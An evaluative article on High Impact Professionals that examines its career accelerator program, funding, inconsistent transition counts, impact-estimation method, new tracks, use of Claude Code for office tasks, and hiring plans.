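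The first part of the reply depends on how large the gap between candidates usually is. If an employer would get 100 units of good from the person it hires and 95 from the runner-up, the placement adds only 5. With a runner-up at 60, it adds 40. Fritz has said that HIP asks employers about this gap and claims little credit when it is very small. That check is sensible, but the 2024 appeal gave only a total of over $1 million in estimated counterfactual impact, without the employers' answers. The total also leaves out what unsuccessful applicants spend on applications, which could be a lot if the IAP encourages many people to seek the same few posts.

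In a forum comment, High Impact Professionals (HIP) listed what holds professionals back: isolation, lack of time and structure, uncertainty about the options, weak motivation and difficulty finding a next step. A six-week course can help with all of these. HIP did not mention a shortage of jobs, but Successif's longer list included a lack of suitable jobs and the fear of a pay cut, which a course can do much less about.

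Friedrich's second point is a better answer to Gao, because a new charity can create jobs. But somebody has to pay for those jobs, so money is important again. Advising a charity or joining its board usually doesn't require a new job, and is close to what HIP had hoped to arrange for professionals in 2021.

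## Growth, staff and reported results, 2025 to 2026

At the end of 2024, HIP had money only until February 2025. Its largest known grant after that came from Open Philanthropy, which had funded it before. *High Impact Professionals General Support 2025* (2025) lists $251,110 over two years for general support. This is almost certainly the grant from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, that HIP credits with extending its runway by two years. It comes to about $125,600 a year, slightly less than the $136,000 that HIP had called its minimum budget, so HIP still needed other donors. Giving What We Can made donating easier by listing HIP as a supported program, which lets people give to HIP through Giving What We Can's website.

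HIP expanded the IAP from about 120 participants in 2024 to more than 200 in 2025. It could do this with only 1.6 full-time-equivalent staff because volunteers led almost all of the course's discussion groups.

In July 2025 HIP advertised two new posts, director of programs and director of marketing, each with a typical salary of $60,000 to $80,000. The director of programs would run the IAP, improve how it chose participants and find new ways to help them change jobs. The director of marketing would write the newsletter, run the LinkedIn account and look for partners. HIP filled both posts that year, mainly to add capacity for 2026. At full-time pay, the two salaries together would cost about as much as HIP's minimum budget for 2025.

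### How HIP counts its impact

HIP follows up with everyone who takes the course and everyone who finds a job through the Talent Directory. In a September 2025 memo, HIP explained how it turns a career change into a dollar figure. It estimates how much good the new role does in a year, then makes deductions for what it calls the individual counterfactual and the program counterfactual. It counts the remainder for 2.5 years, or for the length of the contract if that is shorter.

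Judging by Fritz's account to Clearer Thinking, these cover how much more the participant achieves than the runner-up for the job would have, and how much the course contributed to the move. If HIP valued a role at $100,000 a year, the runner-up would have achieved 70% as much, and the course was half the reason for the move, HIP would claim $15,000 a year, or $37,500 in total. If the runner-up would have achieved 90% as much and the course was a quarter of the reason, the total would fall to $6,250. Both examples are invented, but the claim depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can observe directly.

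The course's share of the credit is especially hard to judge. Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) describes two participants. Ameer Virani had worked in responsible tourism for a decade when he joined the summer 2024 round. The course strengthened his resolve to start a charity. He then went through Charity Entrepreneurship's incubator, where he met his co-founder and received seed money for Scale Welfare, which works on the welfare of farmed fish in Southeast Asia. Simon Ling, a children's doctor, took the course on the advice of someone at 80,000 Hours and called it "a game changer". He later volunteered for a health charity, had occasional calls with HIP, and in June 2025 became executive director of High Impact Medicine, which helps doctors do more good. Several organisations helped each man, and if every organisation claimed most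 of the credit, the total would exceed the good that was done.

HIP asks participants for updates during the course and one, two and six months afterwards, then sends a reminder every six months. It hears less about hires made through the directory, and often much later. For giving pledges, it uses Giving What We Can's estimates of how much extra money a pledge brings in. It gives volunteer projects a token value.

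### Why the counts differ

HIP has published several totals for career transitions, and they cover different people and periods.

| Source of the count | People and period covered | Career transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal, late 2024 | All programs, 2024 so far | At least 20 |
| Annual report for 2024 | All programs, 2024 | 36 |
| Manifund page, early 2025 | First four rounds of the IAP | 38 of 143 participants |
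| Memo, September 2025 | People who took the IAP in 2024 | 43 of 130 participants |
| Annual report for 2025 | All programs, 2025 | More than 50 |
| Call for applications, January 2026 | First seven rounds of the IAP | 76 of 359 participants |
| Call for applications, spring 2026 | First seven rounds of the IAP | 79 of 359 participants |
| Job notice, autumn 2026 | All programs to date | More than 140 |

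For 2024, the lowest figure comes from the appeal, which High Impact Professionals published while about 50 people were still taking the last round. In the annual report, High Impact Professionals raised the total to 36, along with 26 pledges and more than $1.8 million in counterfactual impact. The 43 in the September memo seems to count people by when they took the course, so it would include some who changed jobs in 2025. Adding it to the total for 2025 would probably count those people twice. (The memo also gives 130 participants for 2024 where the annual report has 122, possibly because it includes people who did not finish.)

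The reported total of "50+" for 2025 fits this reading. In early 2025, *Impact Accelerator Program*, High Impact Professionals' funding proposal on Manifund, listed 38 transitions from the course. By January 2026 the number had reached 76, according to *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (Friedrich and Wasteson Wallén, 2026). The directory's confirmed hires rose by at least ten over roughly the same period, so the two increases add up to at least 48, close to the reported total.

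By the same figures, the larger 2025 rounds appear to have produced fewer career transitions per participant. The first four rounds had 143 participants, which leaves 216 for the three rounds in 2025. By September 2025 HIP had counted 48 transitions from the first four rounds, including five from the pilot. This leaves about 31 of the 79 transitions for the 2025 rounds, or 14% of their participants. At a similar stage, the 2024 rounds had produced about 33 transitions from 124 participants, or 27%.

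Stricter counting could explain part of the gap. In its summary of the 2025 report, High Impact Professionals said it had removed a small number of earlier transitions that "did not ultimately materialise". If some of those came from the first four rounds, the 2025 rounds did slightly better than 14%, but closing the gap would take about 27 removals. Perhaps the larger rounds included more people who were not ready to move, or suitable jobs were harder to find. HIP may have noticed the problem, since it planned to use its bigger team in 2026 to turn more participants' interest into career changes.

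The total of more than 140 in autumn 2026 is harder to explain. The 79 from the first seven rounds and the 22 directory hires that HIP knew of in September 2025 add up to at most 101. The other 40 or so would have to come from later rounds, later directory hires and earlier participants who had only recently moved. That is possible, but HIP did not give a breakdown in the notice.

### The $2.5 million estimate

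HIP valued its counterfactual impact in 2025 at $2.5 million, or 16.2 times its costs, which implies that it spent about $154,000. That is plausible for a team of 1.6 with two new directors joining late in the year. It also means that HIP reached its target of 50 transitions for less than the $191,000 it had said it would need. Even if the other programs cost nothing, each transition cost at most about $3,100.

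About 70 people took new giving pledges through HIP in 2025, including 18 who took the lifelong 10% Pledge. HIP expects the extra money these pledges bring to charities to exceed its own running costs. If so, the pledges account for at least $154,000 of the $2.5 million, and the career changes average at most about $47,000 each, or $19,000 a year over 2.5 years. That is a fairly modest value for a senior person's job. A few of the estimates could still be very large, for instance those for people who founded charities.

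The multiplier probably leaves out everyone's time except the staff's. If the course took as long in 2025 as it did the summer before, its participants spent about 5,000 hours on it in total. At $30 an hour, that time would be worth about as much as it cost to run HIP. Including it would cut the multiplier roughly in half, and including volunteers' time would lower it further. The result would still be good if the $2.5 million figure is right.

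These estimates are a useful record of what happened to participants, especially since HIP keeps checking the reported moves and removes any that fall through. They are much weaker evidence that HIP caused the moves, because HIP does not appear to have compared participants with similar people who did not take the course. It could learn a lot by following up with applicants it narrowly turned down. In the September memo, HIP called measuring career changes "a hard problem" and asked other organisations to share their methods.

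HIP also applies the label "high-impact" broadly. In its 2025 job adverts, it counted serving on a nonprofit's board as a high-impact move, along with full-time jobs and new charities. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wrote on HIP's Manifund page that it seemed "extremely impressive" for 16 of 49 participants to be doing high-impact jobs, but he was unsure whether he would agree with HIP's definition and asked what it was. Friedrich replied that she looked forward to discussing it, but did not give a definition there.

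No independent evaluation of HIP seems to be public. Giving What We Can says it doesn't evaluate individual charities, and that it chooses supported programs like HIP because public information suggests they work on an important problem and take a reasonably promising approach. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reports that its career grantees together exceeded expectations in 2025, including on career changes and 10% Pledges, but doesn't give separate results for HIP. One of the funder's open questions is how much to value different kinds of career shift.

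### New programs

In 2025, HIP piloted the Career Impact Track, a self-guided version of the IAP. Participants get a workbook, a partner to hold them accountable and a weekly reminder, but no group led by a facilitator. By September 2025, the pilot had led to 11 giving pledges and no confirmed career changes, though it was probably too soon to expect many. HIP also put a version of its career planning workbook on its website.

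The Talent Directory reached more than 4,500 professionals and 290 organisations in 2025, and had 22 confirmed hires by September that year. HIP tried to raise that number with "Top Candidates", mostly people who reached the final stage of hiring at one organisation but did not get the job. About 40 organisations had shared more than 200 of these candidates. This seems a better use of the directory than adding names, because an employer can learn more from another employer's careful assessment than from a candidate's own profile.

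In May 2026 HIP added a track to the IAP for people who want to start organisations. It offers the normal course plus a group of other aspiring founders, help with a founding plan, and introductions to incubators and advisers. Friedrich, Wasteson Wallén and MacLean (2026), in *Announcing the IAP Entrepreneurship Track*, reported that alumni had founded 15 organisations, seven of them after going through an incubator. They also listed eight nonprofits, three companies that do good directly and seven companies whose founders plan to donate, 18 in total. The extra three may be alumni who had won places at Charity Entrepreneurship but not yet started.

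One reader asked whether the track was a first step towards existing incubators and how its content differed. HIP replied that some alumni had gone on to incubators and others had founded organisations directly, and that the IAP stood out for its community and its attention to personal obstacles. With the track, HIP put Friedrich's answer about the shortage of jobs into practice. HIP's count does not show how many of the 15 organisations are still running or how many people they employ.

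High Impact Professionals' *Introducing* (2026) announced a "High-Impact Alphabet Incubator" as an April Fools' joke. The incubator was supposedly going to start a charity for every letter of the alphabet, including High Impact Zebras.

### Automating the office work

HIP has also begun using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, for routine tasks. HIP's *Claudifying Program Operations at HIP* lists about 350 tasks for each round of the IAP, from marketing to follow-up surveys. Claude does most of the work on 11% of them, or just under 40. It also searches the Talent Directory every day for people who suit new vacancies and drafts a shortlist. A human reviews each draft, and the software cannot send emails itself.

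The largest gain HIP reports is in referrals, where staff recommend participants to organisations that are hiring. Claude collects the requests, drafts the emails and keeps the records, while staff still decide whom to recommend. HIP says this lets it make three to four times as many referrals in about the same time. It has not said how many more people got jobs as a result.

Some of the other gains are small. Claude can now update 15 internal systems at once when someone drops out of the course, but only 1.5% of participants, or about three people, dropped out in 2025. The same tool is more useful for adding new participants and moving people between groups.

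A commenter asked how much work a growing set of automations would take to maintain, and suggested measuring the minutes people spend on each run, including repairs. HIP answered that it doesn't measure this exactly and judges the system mainly by how much more it gets done with the same resources. It also said that changes to its systems had broken the manual process too, so not all of the maintenance is new. Most of its staff use a plan that costs $40 per person per month, and HIP compares the benefit to having another team member. The software is almost certainly worth buying at that price, but HIP probably spends more on the staff time needed to build and check the automations.

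### Plans for a larger team

Automation has not reduced HIP's hiring plans. In autumn 2026, HIP advertised four roles and said it wanted to grow from 5 people to about 14 within two years so it could support hundreds of career transitions a year.

- **Chief of staff or managing director:** would either help Friedrich carry out HIP's main priorities or run the organisation internally.
- **Director of operations:** would start by setting HIP up as an independent nonprofit. In 2025 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, an arrangement in which an established charity provides the legal structure.
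- **Program launch lead or director:** would create new programs, perhaps beginning with a self-guided one open to anyone.
- **Recruitment manager:** would choose participants for the IAP, the step that HIP says currently limits how many people it can help.

Even at the lowest advertised salaries, the four roles would cost $260,000 a year if all were full-time. That is more than the whole two-year grant from Open Philanthropy, and HIP did not name a funder in the notice. Coefficient Giving had said in March that it wanted to expand its most successful grantees. In August, it announced about $13 million for 28 organisations in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). HIP is not among the named recipients, but the list is incomplete, and HIP could also have received money outside that round.

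If selecting participants is what limits HIP, a recruitment manager could help a great deal. The weaker results from the 2025 rounds suggest that HIP is also limited by the share of participants who find a new role after they finish. HIP would need to raise that share, or recruit far more people, to reach hundreds of transitions a year.

### Fritz's book and later work

Fritz published *The High-Impact Professional's Playbook* on 26 January 2026. He wrote it to support HIP's goals by reaching skilled professionals who want to do good but don't know where to begin, including many who have never heard of effective altruism. It contains exercises, as well as stories about people who have made changes in order to do good, many of them IAP participants. He offered 15 early buyers a coaching call with himself or Friedrich.

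The book covers career changes, donations, seats on charity boards and projects in the workplace, so it is closer to HIP's original plan than to its current programs. HIP gave up workplace fundraising as a main activity, but explaining it in a book takes little extra work.

Fritz is still publicly associated with HIP as its co-founder, and the book's sales page is on HIP's website. He had also been head of grantmaking at Ambitious Impact. In a more recent forum comment, he mentioned First Domino, an organisation whose website he had built with Claude, but he did not describe its work.

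### How much of the work leads to AI safety

HIP does not appear to have published its career transitions by cause, so the share that goes to AI safety is unknown, though the available evidence shows it is more than zero. HIP regularly names ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers, among the places its alumni have gone. It also names GiveWell, Charity Entrepreneurship and Malaria Consortium, none of which focuses on AI. Friedrich and her co-authors list AI safety first among five areas in which alumni have founded organisations, but don't give a number for each.

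HIP looks for some participants among people interested in AI. It posted *Applications Open for Impact Accelerator Program* on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI safety. But its programs remain cause-neutral, while 80,000 Hours now concentrates mainly on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's two case studies of HIP alumni concern fish welfare and medicine, though it chose its examples mostly to illustrate careers in global health.

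The most detailed AI case comes from HIP's 2024 appeal. An unnamed participant had left AI safety for three years to focus on meditation, then joined the IAP and regained the motivation to look for work. They became a contractor for Utah's Office of AI Policy, where they forecast AI risks and planned for different scenarios, work the office had not previously intended to do. The participant thought Utah might be the first conservative state to regulate AI and that others could follow. They later co-founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or deserve moral consideration.

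HIP reports that the participant considered its support pivotal. The office had no earlier plans, which also makes it less likely that another contractor would have done the same work. But the participant already had experience in AI safety, so the case is stronger evidence that HIP can bring someone back to the field than that it can recruit professionals from outside.
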